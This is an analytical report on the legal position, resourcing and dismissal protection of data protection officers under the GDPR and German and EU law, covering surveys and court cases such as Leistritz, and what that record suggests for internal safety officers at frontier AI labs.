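# What the record of data protection officers predicts for internal AI safety officers

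## What is a data protection officer, and what protects one?

A data protection officer (DPO) is someone an organisation appoints to advise it on its use of personal data and to check that it follows the law. The post exists across the European Union because of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Each member state also has a supervisory authority, a public regulator that can investigate a controller, fine it or order it to stop. The DPO is an intermediary between the two, paid by the controller but with a legal status that other staff lack. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered a DPO, according to *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) by the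 European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities.

This makes the DPO one of the largest trials of an arrangement that companies building advanced AI might copy, in which an insider's job includes objecting and the employer may not punish them for it. What the trial predicts for AI safety officers depends first on what the law does and doesn't give a DPO.

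### The German origin

Germany required companies to appoint such an officer long before the GDPR. The country's first federal data protection act, of 1977, already contained the duty, though an article by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) from the years just before the GDPR took effect dates it to 2001. According to IAPP, many companies welcomed the rule because a firm with its own officer no longer had to notify the authorities whenever it changed how it processed data. An internal officer who knows the firm's problems can also react faster than a state agency.

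The German officer already had most of the features that the GDPR later spread across Europe. The board appointed the officer but could not fire them for doing the job or block an inquiry into a particular process. The officer advised the board on what the law required, but had no duty to tell the authorities if the board ignored the advice. Axel von dem Bussche, a lawyer at the firm Taylor Wessing, told IAPP that companies in the early days picked more or less anyone who was at hand, and that the role became more professional only after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Pay was already a problem, because employers were not supposed to use salary as leverage over the officer but there was no standard rate to check it against.

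Elsewhere in Europe the post was mostly optional. The GDPR made it compulsory throughout the EU, but for a narrower group of companies than German law covered, and von dem Bussche called the result a compromise.

### Who must appoint a DPO, and for what

Article 37 of the GDPR requires every public authority to appoint a DPO, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. An organisation must also appoint one if its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions. These rules also apply to "processors", firms that handle data on a controller's behalf.

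Article 37 defines neither "core activities" nor "large scale". The *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the EDPB, is still the standard reading of these articles. Under the guidelines, a hospital needs a DPO because it cannot treat patients without health records. A security company that watches shopping centres also needs one. A search engine's processing of data to target advertising counts as large-scale, while a doctor in single practice falls below the large-scale threshold. Payroll and ordinary IT support do not count as core activities, even when they are essential.

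A company outside these groups may appoint a DPO voluntarily, and then all the DPO rules apply, including the protections. It may also hire a privacy adviser without following those rules, but the Working Party insists that it must not call that person a DPO. A DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor, can serve a whole group of companies, and can hold other jobs.

Under Article 39, the DPO must at least inform and advise the organisation and its staff about their obligations, monitor compliance (including training and audits), and cooperate with the supervisory authority. The DPO also advises on impact assessments, the written risk analyses that a controller must make before high-risk processing. This is the DPO's closest involvement in a launch decision. The controller writes the assessment and must seek the DPO's advice. The Working Party wants that advice to cover whether to make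 an assessment, which method and safeguards to use, and whether the assessment's conclusion, to go ahead or not, complies with the law.

### The protections

Articles 37 to 39 contain seven protections. Most are duties on the controller, so the organisation that the officer may have to obstruct also supplies the officer's time, money and access.

1. The controller must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. For the Working Party this means involvement from the earliest possible stage, regular invitations to meetings of senior and middle management, and the DPO's presence when managers take decisions that affect data protection.

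2. The controller must provide the resources that the tasks need, access to the data and the processing operations, and the means for the DPO to stay expert. The GDPR contains no figures. As the EDPB points out, it does not strictly require a deputy, a full-time post or a budget under the DPO's own control. The Working Party offers only a rule of proportion, under which more complex or more sensitive processing calls for more resources.

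3. Nobody may instruct the DPO on how to carry out the tasks. An employer may not prescribe what result an inquiry should reach, how to handle a complaint, which interpretation of the law to adopt, or whether to consult the supervisory authority.

4. The controller may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing the tasks. The Working Party counts a delayed promotion or a withheld benefit as a penalty, and even a threat of one. But the protection depends on the employer's reason. A company may still dismiss a DPO for theft or harassment, and the GDPR lays down no procedure for dismissal. National law can add more, as German law does.

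5. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. The purpose, in the Working Party's account, is that the board should know what the DPO has advised. An annual report is one way to do it. Article 38 leaves open how often the DPO reports and on what.

6. Any other duties that the DPO has must not create a conflict of interests. A DPO cannot hold a post in which he or she decides the purposes and means of processing, because that would mean checking his or her own decisions. As a rule of thumb this excludes chief executives and the heads of marketing, human resources and IT, along with people in more junior posts who make the same kind of decision.

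7. The DPO has a line to the regulator. Article 39 makes the DPO the contact point for the supervisory authority and allows consultation on any matter "where appropriate". The controller must publish the DPO's contact details and give them to the authority. DPOs have a duty of secrecy, but the Working Party holds that it does not stop them from asking the authority for advice.

The DPO may consult the authority, but the three articles do not oblige the DPO to report an employer who has ignored advice. The GDPR stayed close to the old German model in that respect.

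### Advice without a veto

A DPO has no power to block an organisation's decisions. The Working Party states that a DPO's autonomy gives them no decision-making power beyond their tasks in Article 39, which are to advise, monitor and cooperate.

Suppose a retailer wants to track customers through its shops by their phone signals, and the plan is risky enough to need an impact assessment. The retailer writes one and asks its DPO for advice. The DPO replies that the plan is unlawful. Management can still override the DPO, meaning it can proceed against the officer's advice. According to the Working Party's guidelines, the assessment should then record why management rejected the advice, and the DPO should be able to present a dissenting opinion to top management and to the people making the decision. The articles themselves contain only the general duty of direct reporting. If the board still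 wants to proceed, the DPO can turn to the supervisory authority, which has stop authority, the power to halt an activity without management's consent. The supervisory authority can use this power only if it learns of the case.

The controller makes the decisions, so it is responsible for complying with the GDPR and must be able to demonstrate that it does. The DPO is not personally responsible for a breach. This probably makes blunt advice easier to give, since the officer does not risk a fine for missing something. This arrangement also lets management treat the advice as one consideration among several, at its own risk. How large that risk looks to a board depends on how likely the regulator is to investigate and whether it would find the DPO's objection in writing.

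### Reform up to December 2026

Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR still apply as worded in 2016. The main attempt to change the GDPR is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would streamline impact assessments and data breach reporting, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Critics have focused on other parts. In *GDPR Omnibus* (2026), noyb, a campaign group that brings privacy complaints against companies, objects to a narrower definition of personal data, limits on people's right to see their own data, and looser rules for training AI, but mentions no change to the DPO's position.

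The package is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament presented a first draft report in July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The member states agreed their own position on 21 October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They now have to negotiate a final text with Parliament. The most likely effect on DPOs is indirect. If the final law reduces the number of impact assessments, controllers will have to ask DPOs for advice less often.

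Germany may cut its DPO requirements further. Its national law currently requires a DPO in any company where at least 20 people constantly work on automated data processing. Companies of any size also need one if their processing requires an impact assessment, if they transfer personal data commercially, or if they do market or opinion research. A draft bill from the interior ministry, dated 27 November 2026, would delete these national duties from January 2028 and leave only those in Article 37. De lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German data protection blog, points out that the change is in a bill about administrative procedure and that the ministry's announcement does not mention it.

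The draft would also limit Germany's special protection against dismissal to in-house DPOs whose appointment EU law makes compulsory, with no transitional rule. For example, a machine-tool maker with 300 office staff that monitors nobody on a large scale could keep its DPO voluntarily. Article 38 would still protect that officer, but the stronger German rule would not. The bill is only a ministry draft, but it fits the governing coalition's wider plan to give small and medium-sized firms blanket exemptions from data protection rules and make supervision more centralised. *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (Dachwitz, 2026) described that plan in July.

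Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the text in the law firm Fieldfisher's online edition, *Position of the data protection officer*, has the same Article 38. A British bill that lapsed before the 2024 election would have replaced the DPO with a "senior responsible individual" from management, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not revive the idea. The EU's own institutions, which must all appoint a DPO under a parallel regulation, have received more detailed rules. *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) sets out how their regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), interprets the post, and in early 2026 the EDPS added a separate decision on the dismissal of DPOs.

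### Why a lab's safety officer is comparable

A frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, needs someone to judge whether a model is safe to train, use internally or release. This report calls that person or team the safety officer. The role resembles a DPO's in the ways that matter most for influence. Both officers work for the organisation whose plans they judge. They assess harm that would fall largely on outsiders, often just before a launch, and they advise managers who stand to gain from going ahead. But a DPO applies a statute that a regulator enforces, while a safety officer may have to argue from uncertain technical evidence about risks that no statute defines. On the other hand, many DPOs work part-time in organisations where data protection is a side matter, whereas safety is closer to a lab's main business. Because of these differences,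 the record of DPOs is better evidence about the protections themselves than about how safety officers will fare. If a guarantee with legal force did little for DPOs, there is little reason to expect the same guarantee in a company policy to protect a safety officer, unless the lab has something else that makes it work.

### Two surveys and their biases

Much of the evidence on how DPOs fare comes from two surveys, and both need careful handling.

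The larger survey is the EDPB's. Throughout 2023, 25 supervisory authorities examined the position of DPOs, nearly all of them using a common questionnaire. They sent it to 61,962 recipients and received 17,490 completed replies, 15,108 (86%) from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs. About 35% of the organisations replied, against 12% of the DPOs. The EDPB acknowledges that organisations may have presented their compliance more favourably than their DPOs would have. For example, only 12 respondents admitted that they had no DPO although the law required one, and the EDPB considers it highly unlikely that this number reflects the true extent of the problem.

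The authorities also chose and approached their respondents in different ways. Some formally investigated a small number of organisations, while others wrote to every DPO on their register. The Czech authority questioned ministries, the Danish one municipalities, and the Bavarian one only private companies. Answers about compliance were generally more positive in the formal investigations than in the large anonymous surveys, perhaps because respondents under investigation have more reason to be careful. The questionnaire offered only fixed answers, in 24 languages. It had no questions about the organisation's size or the type of data it handled, so readers cannot pick out the large technology companies, which would be the closest match for a frontier lab.

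The EDPB's European figures are means or medians of the national percentages, so each authority counts equally, although individual authorities processed anywhere from 10 to 10,257 replies. A figure of 70% in its report therefore does not mean that 70% of European DPOs, or of their employers, gave that answer. If 90% of respondents were satisfied in the country with 10 replies and 50% in the country with 10,257, the mean would be 70%, but pooling the replies would give just over 50%. The EDPB had a good reason to count authorities equally, because a single authority would have supplied almost three-fifths of the answers in a pooled figure.

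The second survey, also from 2023, is noyb's *DPO survey* (2024). It put 65 questions to 1,048 data protection professionals, about half of them DPOs. Unlike most respondents to the EDPB's exercise, they worked inside the organisations and answered for themselves. But noyb recruited them largely through its own channels, and professionals who follow a group that campaigns for tougher enforcement are more likely than others to think enforcement too weak. noyb also uses the results to support policies it already advocated, higher fines and published decisions. The answers may still be accurate, but noyb goes too far in calling them "objective" data. Some questions also asked respondents to guess about companies in general rather than report on their own. One of these produced the best-known result, that 74% of respondents expected an inspector to find relevant violations at an average company.

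The EDPB's survey probably makes DPOs' situation look better than it is, and noyb's probably makes it look worse. A problem that shows up even when employers fill in the form is likely to be real and may well be larger than the figure suggests. noyb's percentages are better evidence that a kind of pressure exists than of how many DPOs face it.

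## Do officers get the time, money and information they need?

Article 38 of the GDPR requires controllers to give their DPOs the resources the job needs, and most DPOs seem to get them. The EDPB (2024) called the results of its 2023 survey "encouraging" because most DPOs considered that they had the means to do their job, but added that too many did not. The shortfall looks larger when DPOs answer for themselves. In Belgium, in Sweden and in a Europe-wide survey by a confederation of DPO associations, between 44% and 55% said they lacked time or resources.

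### Working time and staff

In the median national survey, 45.8% of DPOs did the job full-time, according to the EDPB, and the national figures ranged from 8% to 83%. A part-time post may be enough for a small organisation with simple processing, but some DPOs have little time to do anything. In Croatia, 83% of roughly 3,000 respondents said that the role was not the DPO's main job, and 31% said that it got less than 5% of working time, or under two hours in a 40-hour week. The Croatian figures come from the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF DPO* (2024), an appendix in which each authority describes its own results. The Croatian authority adds that most of these DPOs get no extra pay for the work, and so have little motive to do it well. The Hungarian authority knows of DPOs who serve more than 100 controllers at once.

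The most detailed evidence on time comes from Sweden. For *Data protection in practice* (2023), the Swedish supervisory authority, IMY, wrote to about 4,600 organisations in March 2022 and received 805 replies from their DPOs. Of the DPOs who replied, 48% said they had enough time to do the job satisfactorily and 44% said they did not. A quarter had no set hours for data protection and fitted it in as needed. Even among full-time DPOs, only 64% said they had enough time, compared with 43% of part-timers.

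When the Swedish DPOs were asked to pick their biggest challenges from a list, 36% chose a lack of staff and only 15% chose a lack of funds for things such as investments. About 43% worked mainly alone, and 40% could get help from colleagues when they needed it, down from 52% in 2019. IMY warns that its response rate was only 23%, so the results do not represent all Swedish DPOs, and that comparisons with 2019 need caution. The bias could run in either direction, because overworked DPOs may have had no time for a questionnaire or may have been especially keen to complain.

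*In the DPO's Own Words*, by Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues, surveyed 1,120 DPOs in spring 2024 for CEDPO, the confederation mentioned above. Of these, 42% had no support staff and another 19% had one full-time equivalent. A third of in-house DPOs spent less than half their working time on the role. Overall, 45% thought their resources were sufficient and 55% said they needed more. CEDPO lobbies for DPOs, and 78% of the respondents were German or French, but the results are similar to those from Belgium and Sweden.

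These shortages also affect the EU's own institutions, which have had to appoint DPOs since 2001, so the GDPR's newness probably doesn't fully explain them. The EDPS's *Results of the Survey on the designation and position* (2024) concluded that a lack of resources was the main issue for these DPOs. Of the 69 who answered, 52 had at least six years' experience in data protection, but only 19 were full-time, 32 had a deputy and 21 had no staff. Only 39 called their resources sufficient.

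Without a deputy, the work stops when the DPO is away. In Croatia, where 83.5% of respondents had no deputy, the data protection authority has met organisations that could not answer its questions during an audit because the DPO was absent and nobody could stand in.

### Training

Most DPOs receive some training, but often not much for a field in which the law changes every year. The most common answer to the EDPB was more than 32 hours a year, given by a median of 24.7% of respondents. A clear majority had 24 hours or less, about three working days, and a median of 4.3% had none. The EDPB doubts that this is enough time to also cover the EU's newer digital laws, including the AI Act.

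DPOs themselves are fairly content with their training and knowledge. In Sweden 70% said they got the training they needed and 18% said they did not, but Gaullier and colleagues found that 38% of DPOs said they lacked some of the knowledge the job required. Expertise is probably weakest in organisations that appointed a DPO only because they had to. In Croatia 29% of respondents said their DPO had no expert knowledge of data protection and held the post because the law required one.

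### Access to information

A DPO can only review what they know about. According to the EDPB, a median of 41.9% of respondents said the DPO always had enough information to do the job, and 44.2% said the DPO had enough most of the time.

Organisations rated DPOs' access to information more favourably than DPOs did. In surveys answered by organisations, an average of 54.7% said that access was always sufficient, compared with 39.5% in surveys answered by DPOs. Most authorities asked only one of the two groups, so the two figures largely come from different countries and don't show how both groups saw the same workplaces. Belgium, which surveyed DPOs, had one of the less favourable results. There, 22% always had enough information, 51% had it most of the time, and 26% had it sometimes, rarely or never. The Belgian DPA's *The role of the DPO* (2024) reports at least 400 replies.

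"Most of the time" could mean that a DPO misses a few trivial changes to the payroll system, or that managers keep quiet about the one project likely to draw an objection. No question in the questionnaire distinguished the two. DPOs also can't report being left out of projects they never hear about, so the gaps are probably wider than they reported.

There is some evidence of deliberate obstruction. The French authority, the CNIL, found one organisation in breach of the GDPR because it denied its DPO access to the mailbox that received people's requests about their own data. In the CEDPO survey, 50% listed "conflict with management and information manipulation" among their difficult experiences at work. That category is too broad to show how often managers mislead DPOs.

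### Private companies and public bodies

Private companies look after their DPOs better than public bodies do. The EDPB compared the four authorities that had questioned only private organisations with the six that had concentrated on the public sector:

| Average share of respondents | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Resources judged sufficient | 91% | 66% |
| DPO has a deputy | 56.3% | 36.4% |
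| DPO has a budget | 56.8% | 26.6% |
| DPO manages the budget, where there is one | 53.4% | 36.3% |

The size of these gaps is uncertain, because the two columns describe different countries and some of the samples were tiny. In Austria, one of the four countries on the private side, the authority surveyed eleven banks. It relied on the banks' own answers and found no significant problems.

Comparisons within one country are more reliable, and they also show more shortages in the public sector. In Belgium 61.3% of public-sector respondents said they lacked resources, against 33.3% in the private sector. In Sweden 54% of DPOs in private companies had enough time, a slightly larger share than in public bodies. The Irish authority's sample consisted of 35 public bodies, 8 non-profits and 23 private organisations, according to Gilligan (2024). A third of them reported insufficient resources,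 and 86% of that third were public, voluntary or non-profit bodies. That is roughly 19 of 43 such bodies, against 3 of 23 private ones.

The Croatian regulator attributes the gap to the law on fines. Croatia exempts many public authorities from GDPR penalties, and the regulator told the EDPB that these bodies therefore give compliance minimal time and effort, whereas private companies fear both fines and bad publicity. It has asked for the power to fine public bodies. Its explanation is plausible, but it is one regulator's view of its own country. Part of the gap must also come from the appointment rules, which require an officer at every public body, however small or uninterested, but only at some private companies.

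Private companies do not always treat their DPOs well either. The Croatian authority praises financial firms for their privacy teams and budgets but reports serious compliance problems in tourism. It says tourism businesses see their guests' data as a lucrative source of income and poorly understand the DPO's role.

### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

More recent data from ISACA, a professional association for people who work in information security, risk and privacy, cover privacy staff in general and not only DPOs. ISACA's *The State of Privacy in 2026* (2026) draws on more than 1,800 respondents worldwide, 485 of them in Europe. In September 2025, 44% of the European respondents said their teams were short of funds. ISACA also reports that 51% of technical privacy roles and 39% of legal ones in Europe were understaffed.

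That is about the same as a year earlier. The figure for underfunding was 45% in the 2025 edition and 41% in 2024, according to Digitalisation World's *Privacy budgets set to decrease in 2025, new research from ISACA reveals*. In both of the last two editions, 54% of Europeans expected their budgets to fall over the coming year. Such forecasts have been too pessimistic before. In ISACA's *Exploring the State of Privacy in 2025* (2025), 48% of respondents worldwide expected a cut. A similar share had expected one the year before, but only 10% had seen one in the previous twelve months.

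The worldwide figures changed more sharply. ISACA (2026) found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. This may reflect real cuts or a different mix of respondents. IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* reports that ISACA approached 47,600 people with privacy or security certificates or privacy job titles. Fewer than 4% took part. Most DPOs have far smaller teams than five, which suggests that the respondents work mainly in larger organisations. The safest conclusion is that underfunding in Europe has neither eased nor clearly worsened since 2024.

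### Why the duty is hard to enforce

The GDPR gives no figure for adequate resources, and few organisations have tried to work one out. In the CEDPO survey, 53% of DPOs said their resources were based mostly on a "best guess", and only 6% said their organisation had compared itself with others. The Irish authority has suggested a template.

Without such a standard, a supervisory authority has to build each case from scratch. The CNIL told the EDPB that proving a lack of resources takes a thorough analysis, and that it struggles to pick the right organisations to investigate unless a current or former DPO makes a formal complaint. An under-resourced DPO who wants the regulator to act may therefore well have to report their own employer first. Regulators can still establish violations. The Czech authority, for example, audited the national ministries and found that the foreign ministry had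 broken the rules on involving and supporting its DPO.

### Who controls the budget

Many DPOs have no budget, and many who have one don't control how it is spent. The EDPB found that a median of 47.0% of DPOs with a budget managed it independently. Multiplying the averages in the table above gives a rough estimate of the share of all DPOs who control a budget: about 30% in private organisations and 10% in public ones. Gaullier and colleagues found 24% in a sample that was about two-thirds private, which is close to what those estimates would predict. Nearly half of their respondents had no budget.

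One supervisory authority told the EDPB that this dependence does two kinds of harm. First, a DPO who needs permission to spend can't respond quickly to urgent problems, such as those that call for outside technical help. Second, if management holds the budget, a DPO may tone down harsh criticism for fear that it will lead to cuts in money or staff in the next round. This can happen even if management neither makes nor intends a threat. It would also leave little trace, because the DPO never puts the objection in writing.

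The argument is reasonable, but it is one authority's judgement. None of these surveys measured whether DPOs with their own budgets give blunter advice than DPOs without them. In the CEDPO survey, 47% listed "operational & financial constraint" among their difficult experiences, but this does not show that they hold back as a result. Letting DPOs manage their own budgets would deal with the delays, but management would still decide the size of next year's budget.

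A safety officer who must ask the teams under review for staff time, computing power and access to a model would be more exposed to shortages than most DPOs, whose resources usually come from the organisation as a whole. A general promise of "adequate" resources would probably not prevent these shortages, especially if the company faces no penalty. If the experience of DPOs is a guide, shortages will usually mean too few hours and incomplete access, and only occasionally an open refusal.

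## Does protection against dismissal work?

In the EDPB's survey, no more than 4.35% of organisations or DPOs in any country reported open retaliation. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the law, because an employer who wants to get rid of a DPO will usually give some other reason. In two cases that went to the highest courts, a German company cited a reorganisation and a French one cited poor performance. The German DPO won, mainly because her national law is stricter than the GDPR, and the French DPO lost.

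### Three strengths of protection

The GDPR's own ban on punishing DPOs for doing their job is the weakest of the three. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gave the leading interpretation in *Leistritz* (2022). The ban covers any decision that ends the DPO's duties, disadvantages the DPO or amounts to a penalty, but only if the decision relates to the DPO's tasks. It protects outside contractors as well as employees. The court added that an employer must still be able to dismiss a DPO who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or does not do the job as the GDPR requires. According to the EDPB, an organisation that breaks the rules on DPOs risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

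Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets an employer remove a DPO from the post, or end the DPO's employment, only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. This applies whatever the employer's motive. The German Civil Code allows dismissal without notice only if, once both sides' interests are weighed, the employer can't reasonably be expected to keep the person even until the notice period ends. The employer must also act within two weeks of learning the facts. Theft would normally qualify, but an ordinary redundancy would not. For a year after the DPO leaves the post, the employer still needs just cause to end their employment. For private companies, these protections apply only where the law requires a DPO.

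Under Article 44(8) of Regulation 2018/1725, each EU institution appoints its DPO for three to five years and may reappoint the same person any number of times. During the term, it may remove the DPO only if the DPO no longer meets the conditions for the job, and "only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor". On this wording, a reorganisation would not justify removal. Unlike Article 38 of the GDPR, Article 44 also protects colleagues who report a suspected breach to the DPO.

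In practice, these protections differ mainly in who has to act. Under the GDPR alone, a DPO has to contest the dismissal afterwards and show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. In Germany, the employer needs a serious reason, and a dismissal without one is void. An EU institution has to get the regulator's agreement before it removes its DPO.

### The Leistritz case

Leistritz AG, a German company, hired a woman known in the EU judgment as LH to lead its legal team from 15 January 2018. It made her DPO from 1 February, and four related companies also appointed her. On 13 July, seven weeks after the GDPR began to apply, Leistritz gave her notice effective 15 August. It said it had decided in June to outsource data protection and most of its legal advice, which left no work for her.

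The two sides disagreed about what happened before the letter. According to LH, Leistritz refused her entry to the building on 5 July, then told her she would lose her job and asked her to hand over her work. She handed over legal affairs and compliance but kept data protection, because nobody had yet removed her as DPO. Leistritz said she had agreed the day before to give up the post. It also sued her for €7,600, the cost of handover meetings she had missed while on sick leave and approved holiday.

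The company's first main defence was that the German rule was invalid, because the GDPR already settled how far the law protects DPOs. Its second was that it had complied with the GDPR, because the restructuring had nothing to do with how LH did her job. A labour court in Nuremberg rejected both arguments in 2019, along with the claim for €7,600. The court reasoned that if reorganising were enough to justify removing a DPO, an employer could end the protection at will.

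The regional appeal court, the Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg, agreed in *2 Sa 274/19* (2020). It held that replacing an internal DPO with an external one for organisational, financial or staffing reasons does not count as just cause, and that the protection applies even during a new employee's probation. It also rejected Leistritz's second defence, that the company needed a more professional DPO because mistakes in data protection carried high risks. Those risks were already foreseeable when it hired LH, since the GDPR dated from 2016. The court reasoned that if the company now needed more professionalism, it must have thought LH was not professional enough. It had therefore removed her at least partly because of how she performed her tasks, which also broke the GDPR. Leistritz also did not explain why it could not have given her more time for data protection.

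This last part of the reasoning looks weaker now that the Court of Justice has said employers must be able to dismiss a DPO who does the job badly. But it shows that a court can test an employer's explanation by asking what had changed since the appointment.

Leistritz appealed again, and Germany's federal labour court asked the Court of Justice whether a member state may protect DPOs more strictly than the GDPR does. Most German legal scholars thought it could. A minority objected that the extra protection conflicted with EU law and put economic pressure on companies to keep a DPO long term. In June 2022 the Court of Justice agreed with the majority, because rules on dismissal belong to social policy, where the EU sets minimum standards and member states may go further. But member states may not completely bar employers from dismissing an unqualified DPO.

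Two months later the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 225/20* (2022) settled the case in LH's favour. The federal labour court found the German rule compatible with EU law and a proportionate limit on the employer's constitutional freedom to run its business. Leistritz had given ordinary notice, which the court held was invalid even if there was just cause for dismissal.

The ruling still leaves some room to dismiss a DPO. *BAG follows ECJ ruling*, a commentary by Niemann and Wypych, partners at the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the court found the company's case for restructuring too general but did not rule out dismissal for restructuring altogether. It might be lawful if the employer would otherwise have to pay a former DPO for years without having any work for them. The court also thought that removing an unsuitable DPO from the post is normally enough, without ending their employment.

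The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *9 AZR 621/19* (2023) confirmed that EU law allows the German rule on removing a DPO from the post, which had still been unclear. That rule is separate from the one on ending a DPO's employment. On the same day, the court's *9 AZR 383/19* (2023) found that a company could remove a DPO who also chaired its works council, because the two roles conflict. Employers can therefore remove a DPO under the German rule if a court accepts their reason.

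LH won in every court, but the rulings protected her employment better than her oversight of the company. She had been DPO for less than six months when Leistritz dismissed her, and the final ruling came four years later. The Nuremberg labour court ordered the company to keep her on as head of legal affairs while the case continued. It found no legal basis for making the company give her the DPO's work as well, and that point was not part of the appeal. The company said an outside firm took over data protection two days after the dismissal letter, but LH disputed this.

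### A French DPO who lost

The result was different in the Conseil d'État's *N° 459254* (2022), a ruling by France's highest administrative court. The DPO, named only as Ms C, did the job full-time and had better resources than most. She had a team of three, controlled a large budget, and ran a steering committee that included senior executives. Her employer dismissed her, and she complained to the CNIL that the company had not respected her independence or given her adequate resources. The CNIL closed the complaint in October 2021, and she asked the court to overturn that decision.

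The company told the CNIL that it had dismissed her for failings in her work. It said she had not produced a roadmap it had requested, had repeatedly warned of breaches without giving reasons or documents, had not answered staff questions, and had deliberately made herself unavailable. It also accused her of breaking internal rules by approaching members of a team without their manager's approval and taking leave without telling her superiors in time. In 2019 she had received less than the maximum performance bonus, which the company also attributed to her work.

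The Conseil d'État rejected her case and ordered her to pay the company €1,000 in costs. It held that the GDPR does not stop an employer from dismissing a DPO who does the job badly or breaks rules that apply to all staff, as long as those rules are compatible with the DPO's independence. Ms C had not argued that they were incompatible. The court acknowledged that some of the alleged facts might not be certain. But the CNIL has wide discretion over which complaints to pursue, and it does not have to give reasons on a complaint like this one. The court would correct a mistake in the CNIL's assessment only if the mistake was obvious.

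Ms C may simply have been bad at her job, but some of the accusations could also describe a DPO who was doing it well. An officer who suspects that a team is breaking the law may have good reason to question its members before their manager knows. Managers may also call a warning poorly documented because they dislike it. The French court did not decide whether the dismissal was lawful under French employment law, only whether the regulator had made an obvious mistake in refusing to act against the company. A German court would have asked whether the failings she was accused of were serious enough to justify dismissal without notice.

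### How to read the survey figure

The EDPB reports that in the 2023 survey, between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, said their organisation had dismissed or penalised its DPO for performing the DPO's tasks. The highest figure probably comes from the EU institutions, where 3 of 69 respondents (4.35%) reported such treatment to the EDPS.

These DPOs have the strongest formal protection of all, so the figure fits poorly with the view that stronger rules mean less retaliation. But it is based on only three cases, and with two it would have been 2.9%. The question also covered lesser penalties, which an institution can impose without the regulator's consent. At the time of the survey, the EDPS had never taken corrective measures against an institution for breaking the rules on DPOs, though it said it might look into the three cases.

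The low figures could mean that the ban deters employers. A company that knows about the Leistritz case, or about the possible fine, has good reason not to punish its DPO. The survey can't test this explanation, because it covers neither how often employers punish privacy advisers who lack a DPO's protection nor how often they punished DPOs before the GDPR.

Another possibility is that DPOs rarely do anything that would provoke a dismissal. The survey didn't measure the relevant figure, which is the share of DPOs punished among those who seriously opposed something management wanted. Suppose 1% of all DPOs suffer retaliation, but only 5% ever seriously oppose management. If employers punish nobody else, then 20% of the DPOs who seriously oppose management are punished. The fear of budget cuts that one authority described to the EDPB would lower the overall rate of retaliation, since a DPO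 who softens an objection gives management no reason to retaliate.

The evidence best supports a third explanation, that organisations do not report all retaliation. Most of the answers came from employers, and the EDPB says conflicts of interest may have reduced the number of reports. A DPO who has lost the job is also unlikely to fill in the form. The EU institutions' figure fits this explanation, because DPOs there largely answered for themselves.

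Employers can also answer "no" in good faith. Leistritz would probably have done so, since it insisted in court that its decision had nothing to do with LH's work as DPO. The French company told the CNIL that it had never sanctioned Ms C, directly or indirectly. If both had filled in the questionnaire, the statistics might have shown no retaliation in two of the best-documented disputes over the dismissal of a DPO.

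Open retaliation against DPOs is probably uncommon, because few DPOs at EU institutions reported it in the survey. But the survey can't show whether the law prevents it, or how often a DPO leaves after a conflict and the employer gives another reason for the departure.

### Ways around the rule

An employer who wants to keep control over a DPO can appoint one for a limited time. Article 44(8) requires the EDPS's consent for a dismissal but does not mention a decision not to reappoint. A DPO near the end of a three-year term may therefore have reason to please management despite the consent rule. The GDPR has no minimum term. Refusing to renew a contract because of the DPO's advice might count as a penalty under the broad definition in Leistritz. But the DPO would have to prove the reason, and an employer rarely needs to give one when a contract expires.

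Strict protection may even encourage companies to use temporary appointments or external DPOs, which Niemann and Wypych say are likely to remain among the "safest instruments" for companies that want flexibility. The strongest protection would then go mostly to DPOs whose employers did not expect trouble from them. Management also chooses the DPO and can pick someone cautious.

Across the EDPB's national results, an average of 70% of DPOs were members of staff, so up to 30% were external. The GDPR protects external DPOs too, but labour law does not, because they are not the client's employees. A client can also let their contract run out. LH counted as an external DPO at the four companies related to Leistritz. The Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg upheld those appointments on an avoidable formality, because Leistritz had not proved that it could act for the other companies when it tried to end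 the appointments.

Reorganisation can also remove the legal basis for the protection. In *2 AZR 223/19* (2019), decided under the German law that preceded the GDPR, the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that a DPO's special protection ends when the workforce falls below the size at which a DPO is compulsory. The DPO then has only the further year of protection. The German draft bill of November 2026 would, if enacted, end the special protection of many DPOs at once.

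An employer can also leave the DPO in the post and take the work away by handing it to someone else or no longer inviting the DPO to meetings. This breaks the duty to involve the DPO and may count as a disadvantage under Article 38, but there is no dismissal for a court to declare void. Leistritz shows how hard it can be to get the work back even after a court rules the removal invalid.

Finally, a DPO can resign or leave by agreement. Before Leistritz dismissed LH, they discussed ending her contract by mutual consent but failed to agree. If she had accepted an offer, no court would have examined the company's reasons. The EDPS did not ask institutions why their previous DPOs had left, so a DPO who left under pressure would not appear in its figures.

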